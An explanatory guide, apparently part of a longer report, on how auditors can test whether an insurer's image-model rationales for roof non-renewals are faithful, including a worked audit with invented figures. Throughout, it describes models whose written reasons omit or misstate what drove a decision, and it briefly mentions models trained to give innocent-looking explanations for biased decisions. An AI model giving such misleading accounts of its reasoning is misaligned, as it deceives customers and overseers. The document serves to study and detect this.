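The international standard is likely to become stricter. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard, proposed a revision. Australia's standards board, the AUASB, summarises it in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Information would become audit evidence only after an auditor had applied procedures to it, so an untested rationale would not count. Auditors would also have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it,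 using whichever of five attributes matter: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The words "missing shingles" could be authentic, because the model wrote them, and still be an inaccurate account of what caused the recommendation.

The proposal is open for comment until 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standard, which would take effect about 18 months after approval.

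A recent US change, now in force, applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, the auditor must find out where the information came from and test either whether the company modified it or the company's controls over it. The roof auditor has the same problem, because the vendor's model writes the rationale but the insurer's software stores it. If the software shortens each rationale or replaces it with the closest reason on an approved list, the file doesn't contain the model's original wording. The auditor can check for this by comparing some of the insurer's records with the vendor's copies.

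### What a rationale can and can't prove

| Claim | From the file alone | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrote "missing shingles" | Yes, if the log is reliable | Yes |
| The insurer gave the customer this reason | Yes, if the file has the letter and a record of sending it | Yes |
| Shingles are missing in the photograph | Only if the file includes the photograph | Yes |
| The missing shingles affected the recommendation | No | Yes, for the photographs and model version tested |
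| Nothing else affected the recommendation | No | No |

The first two claims are modest, but they can be enough to establish a violation. If a lender's letter gives no specific reason when the law requires one, the auditor doesn't need to know what caused the refusal. A letter that does give a reason commits the company to it. If the insurer later tells a court that it dropped the customer because of a sagging ridge, the customer can produce the letter, which cites the shingles.

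The third and fourth claims need different evidence, even though they concern the same shingles. A roof inspector can confirm that shingles are missing, but only an edit and its controls can show that the missing shingles affected the model's answer. The FRC similarly says that evidence that warehouse stock exists does not replace evidence of its value.

No test can establish the last claim, because nobody can test every feature of a photograph.

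Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may pick out suspicious items to examine, but she can't project the results to the rest. If she tests 20 letters that customers complained about and finds false reasons in 12, she can't report that 60 percent of the insurer's letters give false reasons, because that would require a random sample. If she tests 59 randomly chosen letters and finds no false reasons, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the letters contain one. If she expects to find one false reason, she should plan to test 93 letters.

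The standard also lets auditors test every item, which makes sense when they can automate the procedure. An auditor could use software to edit the photograph used in each of a month's non-renewal decisions and rerun the model on the edited versions, though people would still have to check a sample of the edits.

When management refuses to provide a statement the auditor has requested, the FRC treats the refusal itself as evidence. If the vendor refuses to let the auditor rerun the roof model, she should include the refusal in her report and shouldn't describe the rationale as supported, although the refusal doesn't prove that the rationale is false.

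### The record needed to repeat a test

Auditors use the word "reperformance" for independently carrying out a procedure that the company originally performed. For the roof model, this means giving the same system the same input and then repeating the edits. The insurer and the auditor need to keep the following:

| Item | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The original file, and the version the model received | Resizing may have blurred the stamp or the shingles |
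| Prompt | All instructions, in order, including the later request for a reason | Different wording may produce a different rationale |
| Model | The exact version, and the version of the insurer's software | The rerun may test a different system |
| Settings | The randomness setting, any random seed, and length limits | The answers may vary more or less than they did originally |
| Output | The full text, including any chain of thought, with the time | Nobody can tell what the insurer's software removed |
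| Edits | Each edited photograph, the instructions and the editing model | Nobody can check whether an edit changed something else |
| Judging | The judge's version, instructions, scores and reasons | A different judge may give a different result |

Ding and colleagues recommend keeping much of this for audits, including prompts, random seeds, the outlines of edited areas and the judge's reasons. The last row matters because Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell when they changed the judge, and the drop was probably too large to be due to chance. A report that gave only the score would be almost useless to anyone trying to repeat the test.

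The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep records, but these needn't include most of these items, so an auditor has to ask for them. She should also record a hash of every file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. If the insurer stored the photograph's hash on the day of the decision, the auditor can later confirm that she has the same photograph.

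Even with a complete record, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the original output, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. The auditor should therefore repeat the original query many times. If the model recommends non-renewal in 48 of 50 runs, the recommendation on file is typical of the system. If it does so in only 20, the recommendation was partly due to chance, and the customer would not learn this from a rationale about shingles.

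### When the vendor updates or retires the model

An insurer that uses a hosted model sends each photograph to the vendor's computers and has no copy of the model. If the vendor retires the version the insurer used, the insurer still has the photograph and the rationale but can no longer rerun the model to test the rationale. An update under the same name is worse in one respect, because the rerun still works and the auditor may not realise that she is testing a different model.

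Financial auditors have long had a milder version of this problem. The FRC warns that some electronic information can't be retrieved after a certain time, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep it, or do the audit work while it is still available. It also allows auditors to use evidence from earlier audits only if they determine whether anything relevant has changed since. A test of last year's roof model is therefore good evidence about last year's letters, but it is good evidence about this year's letters only if the model, prompt and software are still the same.

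The insurer's safest option is to test a random sample of its decisions in the week it makes them, and to store the edited photographs and the results. It should also give the model the same set of photographs every week. If the recommendations on these suddenly change, the vendor has probably changed something, even if the version number is the same. Alternatively, the insurer could use a model it can download and keep, such as Qwen3-VL, or negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to preserve old versions.

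If the old version of the model is no longer available, the auditor can still check the letter against the photograph and look for similar roofs in the file. She can also test the new version, but the results are evidence only about that version. For the original letter, she should report that she couldn't test the reason, not that the reason was false.

### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

A vendor might refuse to hand over an old model but agree to prove that the model produced a particular explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for a bank that wants to keep its model secret. The method is meant to stop the bank from using one model to refuse applicants and a less objectionable one to generate explanations, or from swapping models after an audit.

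In their system, the bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later find different weights that match it. Then, for each applicant, the bank supplies a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the applicant that the bank ran the agreed explanation method on the committed model, without revealing anything else about the weights.

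The explanation method is a version of LIME, a popular technique that describes how a model behaves near one input. It generates $n$ slightly altered applications $z_1,\dots,z_n$, runs the model $f$ on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers:

$$\hat{w}\in\arg\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\left(f(z_i)-w^{\top}z_i\right)^2+\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives more weight to applications close to the original, and the last term pushes the weights of unimportant features towards zero. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. A dishonest bank could choose altered applications that made its model look harmless, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which altered applications are used. The proof checks that the weights are close to the best possible ones, which takes less work than repeating the search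 for them.

With 300 altered applications, a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, and the proof was at most about 13 kilobytes. A version that first searches for a nearby application with the opposite answer took nearly five minutes to prove. These times and proof sizes are reasonable, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the applications had only 14 to 23 features.

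Proofs for language models take far longer to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the existing system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every token needed its own proof, a 40-token rationale from the larger model would take about nine hours to prove. These are text models, so a VLM would also need a proof for its visual encoder.

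Researchers are reducing this overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a protocol in which the company reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole computation. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows to 3.4 megabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many computers can share the work. The verifier also checks that the committed weights match the model the company announced.

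A proof of this kind would be strong evidence that the explanation on file came from the system the insurer says it uses, but not that the explanation is faithful. Suppose the vendor proves that the committed roof model wrote "missing shingles" when given the photograph, the word "non-renewal" and a request for a reason. The proof shows that the computation that produced this rationale ran correctly, but the rationale could still be false, because the date stamp may have caused the recommendation.

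Yadav and colleagues list faithfulness as a separate condition for trusting an explanation, and they say *ExpProof* can't stop a company from training a model to make biased decisions and give innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of how the company trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on such proofs for language models and reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token check, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. But even an honestly trained model can write an unfaithful rationale.

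Proving the result of a test would be more useful. The vendor could commit to the roof model's weights and then prove what the model recommended for the original photograph and for the one with the stamp removed. The auditor would learn whether the stamp mattered without seeing the weights. If she can visit the vendor's premises, she can check this more cheaply by comparing the hash of the stored weights with one recorded on the day of the decision, then watching the vendor run the model on the edited photographs.

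### Human review as evidence

Insurers may also cite their employees' approval as evidence that the rationales are sound. The strength of this evidence depends on what the employees could see and what they were trying to judge.

He and colleagues tested how well people can judge a VLM's answer from its explanation. Participants saw a question about a picture, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and decided whether the answer was right. One group saw only the explanation, while others also saw a score for its quality. The questions came from two collections, 100 from each. For each collection, 30 people gave 300 judgements under each condition.

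The most helpful score combined their check of visual details with contrastiveness, their measure of how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer over the alternatives. In their example of the photograph that supposedly showed noon, the explanation scored only 0.57 for contrastiveness because it also fitted "afternoon" quite well. Multiplying this by the 0.50 for visual details gives about 0.29, a clear warning.

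On one dataset, A-OKVQA, showing people this combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. Over-reliance, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers, fell by 15.4 points, and the rate at which they rejected right ones fell by 5.3 points. People who had only the explanation were therefore making many mistakes that a better signal could prevent. The control group also saw the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show that explanations caused those mistakes. He and colleagues cite earlier studies for that claim. They also excluded "unsure" responses, so the results cover only cases in which people committed to a judgment.

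The researchers also found that people's decisions hardly changed when the same score had a different label, such as "AI confidence". People seem to have followed the number without much regard for what it measured. If an insurer, for example, displays a badly calibrated confidence score beside each rationale, its reviewers could make worse decisions.

The participants were in much the same position as a customer who receives a letter without the photograph. The insurer's employee can look at the roof, so she should be better at catching a rationale that wrongly says shingles are missing. But she can't see whether the shingles caused the recommendation, so her approval is evidence only that the rationale describes the roof correctly.

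An auditor can measure how good that evidence is. For example, the auditor could mix 40 test files into the employee's usual work, 20 of them with a rationale that mentions a defect the photograph doesn't show. If the employee approves 15 of those 20, her approval of the other files is weak evidence. The employee shouldn't know which files are tests because, as the FRC warns, people may work differently when someone is observing them.

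### Independence and competence of the auditor

The source of a test result matters as much as the source of a rationale. Companies often give financial auditors the work of an outside expert, such as a valuer, and the FRC requires auditors to evaluate that expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Threats to objectivity include having a financial interest in the result and reviewing one's own work, so a consultant who wrote the roof model's prompts shouldn't decide whether its rationales are faithful. The PCAOB expects more persuasive evidence when a company can influence its expert's judgement, so if the vendor supplies its own test report, the auditor should repeat some of the tests.

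Competence is specific to the task. The FRC points out that an actuary who specialises in property insurance may know little about pensions. An expert in data security may not know how to design a control edit. An audit of the roof model needs expertise in VLMs, statistics and recognising roof damage, as well as legal advice on what the insurer must explain. One person is unlikely to have all these skills.

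Existing standards for AI auditors don't cover this work in any detail. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence about how a company manages AI, but it can't establish what caused one customer's non-renewal.

Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits of some AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit obligations begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. They apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

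The law has sensible rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor's pay can't depend on the results and that the developer must provide the access the auditor reasonably needs. An insurer could copy all of these terms into a contract for an audit of its explanations.

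The law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have established standards such as AS 1105, but AI auditors have much less guidance, so the phrase leaves a lot to their judgement.

These audits won't cover the roof model's recommendations. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that they check whether developers follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons or escaping its developer's control. A vendor could pass every year while its model's explanations cited missing shingles for decisions that depended on a date stamp. If an insurer offers the published summary of such an audit as support for its letters, the auditor should reject it as irrelevant, even if the audit was independent and competent.

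## A worked audit of one insurer's explanations

All figures about the insurer in this audit are invented. A state insurance department has received complaints about the home insurer's non-renewal letters, many of which cite missing shingles as the reason. It hires an outside auditor and asks her whether the missing shingles affected the model's recommendations, and whether the neighbouring property did.

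The department asks about the neighbours because insurers' photographs often include the house next door. United Policyholders' *Roof wars* reprints a press report about a woman in Santa Cruz, California, whose insurer sent her a photograph of her neighbour's roof instead of her own.

The auditor can run the version of the model that produced the letters, with the original prompt and settings. Before she starts, she writes down which edits she will make and that she will count a change only if the model switches from recommending non-renewal to recommending renewal.

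### Drawing the files

In the first half of 2026, the insurer sent 6,000 non-renewal letters whose rationale cited missing shingles. The auditor numbers them and has a computer pick 300 at random. If the insurer chose the files, it could pick the roofs with the most obvious damage, and the auditor would learn little about the other letters. The margins of error below would also be meaningless, because they measure only the chance variation from random sampling.

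An insurer can give an auditor an unrepresentative sample without meaning to. NAIC's *Section D of Chapter 14—Sampling* (2014), a draft for its examiners' handbook, describes a company whose programmers reduce 500,000 policies to a list of 500 before the examiners choose 50. The list of 500 might leave out a postcode, or two weeks in May. The auditor therefore asks for the complete list and compares its total with the insurer's mailing records.

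She could get a more precise answer from a larger sample. According to the same draft, estimating a rate near 50 percent to within three points takes 1,067 files. But each file needs three edits, so people would have to check 3,201 edits instead of 900.

The sample also can't reveal letters that blame moss when the missing shingles had led to the recommendation.

### Checking the photographs and the edits

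The auditor first checks that each photograph shows the customer's own house and that shingles are missing. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) warns about images of the wrong property. If she found one, she would count it separately rather than replace the file, because the letter would already be wrong. All 300 photographs pass.

She then makes three edited versions of each photograph:

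- The shingles are back in place.
- A patch of wall of about the same size is a different colour (the control edit).
- The neighbour's worn roof looks new. The visible part of it is about as large as the damaged area, so the same control works for both.

Two roof inspectors look at all 900 edits without seeing the model's answers. They reject 130 first attempts, mostly because of smeared shingles, and the auditor redoes those until both inspectors accept them. She reports the rejections, the reasons for them and how often the inspectors disagreed. Some disagreement is normal. The two people who checked edits for Ding and colleagues in 2026 agreed in 111 of 128 cases on whether the edit was valid.

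In this audit, every photograph has three acceptable edits. Suppose instead that 20 roofs had been impossible to repair convincingly, and that the recommendation had changed for 174 of the other 280. Ding and colleagues leave such cases out of their scores, which would give a rate of 174/280, or 62 percent. But roofs that are hard to edit may also be the most badly damaged, so the auditor should show how much the missing results could change the rate. It would be 174/300, or 58 percent, if none of the 20 recommendations had changed, and 194/300, or 65 percent, if all of them had. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, auditors should ordinarily use the less favourable assumption when they test a company's controls.

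### The results

The auditor reruns the 300 original photographs, and the model recommends non-renewal for all of them again. She then runs the edited versions.

| Edit | Recommendations changed | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles repaired | 186 of 300 | 62% | ± 5.5 points |
| Control edit | 24 of 300 | 8% | ± 3.1 points |
| Neighbouring property changed | 45 of 300 | 15% | ± 4.0 points |

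The margins come from the usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, where $\hat p$ is the rate and $n$ the number of files:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For the repaired shingles, this is $1.96\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/300}=0.055$. For the control edits, it is $1.96\sqrt{0.08\times0.92/300}=0.031$, and for the neighbouring property $1.96\sqrt{0.15\times0.85/300}=0.040$.

The formula assumes that the 300 results are independent. Results for houses photographed by the same aircraft in the same light may be correlated, which would make the true margin wider. With 60 groups of five photographs and a correlation of 0.2 between results within each group, the first margin would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4\times0.2}$, from 5.5 to 7.4 points.

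Because all three edits start from the same photographs, the auditor can compare them file by file. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this kind of comparison because it cancels out the variation that the files share. Let $b$ be the number of files in which only the first edit changed the recommendation, and $c$ the number in which only the control did. The difference between the rates is $(b-c)/n$, and its margin is

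$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

| Compared with the control | $b$ | $c$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles repaired | 168 | 6 | 54 ± 6.1 points |
| Neighbouring property changed | 35 | 14 | 7 ± 4.5 points |

So the missing shingles clearly affected many recommendations, although 54 points is a better estimate of the effect than 62. The neighbouring property had a much smaller effect, but chance probably doesn't explain it. McNemar's test, with the correction used in *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for comparing models, gives $(|35-14|-1)^2/49=8.2$. Chance alone would produce a result at least this large about four times in 1,000.

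### What the rationales left out

The auditor reads the original rationales for the 45 files in which changing the neighbouring property changed the recommendation. Three of the rationales give that property as a reason, so the disclosure rate is 6.7 percent.

The usual formula breaks down for such a small count, because it gives an interval from −0.6 to 14 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, among other methods:

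$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=3/45$, $n=45$ and $z=1.96$, it runs from 2.3 to 17.9 percent.

As with the date stamp, some of these changes may have had another cause. The control edits changed 24 recommendations, so perhaps only about 21 of the 45 changes were due to the neighbour's roof. If all three mentions were among those 21, the disclosure rate would still be very low, at 14 percent. The omission matters to customers because they can't repair a neighbour's roof. Regulators also don't expect to see this kind of risk in these letters. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Understanding How Insurers Evaluate Roof Risk* lists missing shingles, moss and overhanging branches as examples of what may concern an insurer, but not the condition of the house next door.

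People can easily read 45 rationales. If the auditor had thousands and used a language model to sort them, she would need people to label a random sample so that she could correct her estimates for the model's mistakes. Arawjo found that statistical tests on a model's uncorrected scores produce too many false positives, even when the model agrees closely with people.

### If the test had found no failures

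Suppose the repairs had changed all 300 recommendations. The usual formula would give a failure rate of 0 percent with a margin of zero, which would wrongly suggest certainty. The auditor should ask instead how high the true failure rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300 random files:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

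A true rate of about 1 percent, or about 60 of the 6,000 letters, is therefore still possible. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the sample size.)

### The 114 recommendations that did not change

Repairing the shingles left the recommendation at non-renewal in 114 files, or 38 percent. This doesn't mean that all of those letters are false, because the result has three possible explanations. Some of the roofs may be like the one with two defects, where either was enough for non-renewal. In other files, the shingles may have had no effect, or the model may still have detected damage in a repair that both inspectors had accepted.

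To tell these possibilities apart, the auditor first repairs every visible roof defect in the image. If the recommendation changes to renewal, she makes another version in which the missing shingles are the only defect. This follows the approach to sufficiency in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which holds one feature fixed while the others vary.

| Every defect repaired | Only the shingles missing | Files | Interpretation |
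|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Non-renewal | 52 | Missing shingles were enough, and so was something else on the roof |
| Renewal | Renewal | 29 | Missing shingles were not enough, and the other defects were |
| Non-renewal | Not tested | 33 | Something other than the visible defects was enough, or the model misread the repair |

The stated reason holds up in the first 52 files, even though it failed the original test, but it looks false in the 29 files. For a roof with only one other defect, the auditor has now tried all four combinations, and the missing shingles never made a difference. For a roof with more defects, the shingles could still have mattered in combination with one of the others, so she would have to test more combinations.

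The 33 files need a different test. The auditor can also change the neighbouring property, or check the text the model received, such as the age of the roof. Real photographs taken after a repair would show whether the editing caused the result.

These counts are approximate, because about one control edit in twelve changed the recommendation. The auditor should repeat the test on a customer's photograph with a second image editor before telling her that her letter was wrong.

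### Wording the finding

An examiner could use these three sentences:

The audit tested a random sample of 300 of the insurer's 6,000 non-renewals from January to June 2026 that cited missing shingles. Editing the photograph to repair the shingles changed the model's recommendation in 186 cases (62 percent, ± 5.5 points), while control edits changed it in 24 (8 percent, ± 3.1 points). In the 114 cases where the repair did not change the recommendation, further tests supported the stated reason in 52 and did not support it in 62. Editing only the neighbouring property in the photograph changed the recommendation in 45 of the 300 cases (15 percent, ± 4.0 points), and the rationale named that property in three of those 45.

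The insurer might prefer this version:

> An independent audit confirmed that the insurer's explanations are accurate in most cases and that missing shingles, not neighbouring properties, cause its non-renewals.

The auditor tested only letters that cited missing shingles, so she can't vouch for explanations that cite moss or gutters. A recommendation can also depend on both the shingles and the neighbouring property, in which case a letter that mentions only the shingles is true but incomplete. The insurer also doesn't say what period its claim about cause covers, although the vendor may have updated the model in July.

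The tests failed to support the stated reason in 62 of 300 letters, or 21 percent, with a margin of 4.6 points. A critic who announced that 38 percent of the letters gave a false reason would also be overclaiming. The 21 percent result is still serious, because under the NAIC's 2014 draft, examiners would presume that an error rate above 10 percent (7 percent for claims) indicates a general business practice. Whether an unsupported reason counts as an error depends on state law. In Maine, the insurer has to prove its reason for a non-renewal, according to the Maine Bureau of Insurance (2025), so a reason that merely lacks support could be a problem there.

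### The same results for a lender or an X-ray product

Suppose a lender's refusal notices cited rust on applicants' vans, and the tests gave the same numbers. Regulation B requires each notice to give accurate principal reasons, so the lender couldn't defend the 62 unsupported notices by pointing to the other 238. If changing the background behind a van would have reversed a refusal, the background was probably a principal reason, and a notice that cites only the rust is inaccurate even if the rust mattered too.

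The same results for a chest X-ray product that cites a nodule wouldn't by themselves show that the maker had broken device law, which mainly concerns performance, but they could contradict a claim that the written reason "shows why" the model gave its answer. The 114 unchanged answers might be less worrying, because signs of disease elsewhere in the image could justify the same answer. But if changing a hospital's label altered 15 percent of answers, the maker should urgently test the product's accuracy on scans without that label, since patients could be harmed regardless of the explanations.

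### When to decline to give a finding

IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires financial auditors to modify their opinion if they can't obtain sufficient appropriate evidence that the accounts are free of material misstatement. Under India's version of the standard, *SA 705 (Revised)*, they can give a qualified opinion instead of withholding the whole opinion if the possible effects are material but not pervasive. Similarly, if only the edits to the neighbouring property had failed, the roof auditor could report on the shingles and decline to report on that property.

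If the insurer or its vendor restricts the auditor's work, she should first ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she should tell the insurer's board and look for another way to get the evidence, as the Indian standard reproduced by TaxGuru requires of financial auditors.

She should decline to give any finding about what caused the recommendations if one of these problems remains:

- She can't run the version of the model, prompt and software that produced the letters.
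- The insurer chose the files, or she can't confirm that its list was complete.
- The model's answers to the unedited photographs vary so much that she can't distinguish the effect of an edit from chance.
- Control edits change the recommendation about as often as repairs do.
- The inspectors reject too many edits. If only 150 of the 300 roofs had acceptable repairs and 93 of those recommendations changed, the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 31 to 81 percent.
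- The vendor saw the test photographs in advance and could have adjusted the model to them.
- The insurer or vendor insists on removing the control results or the unsupported cases from her report.
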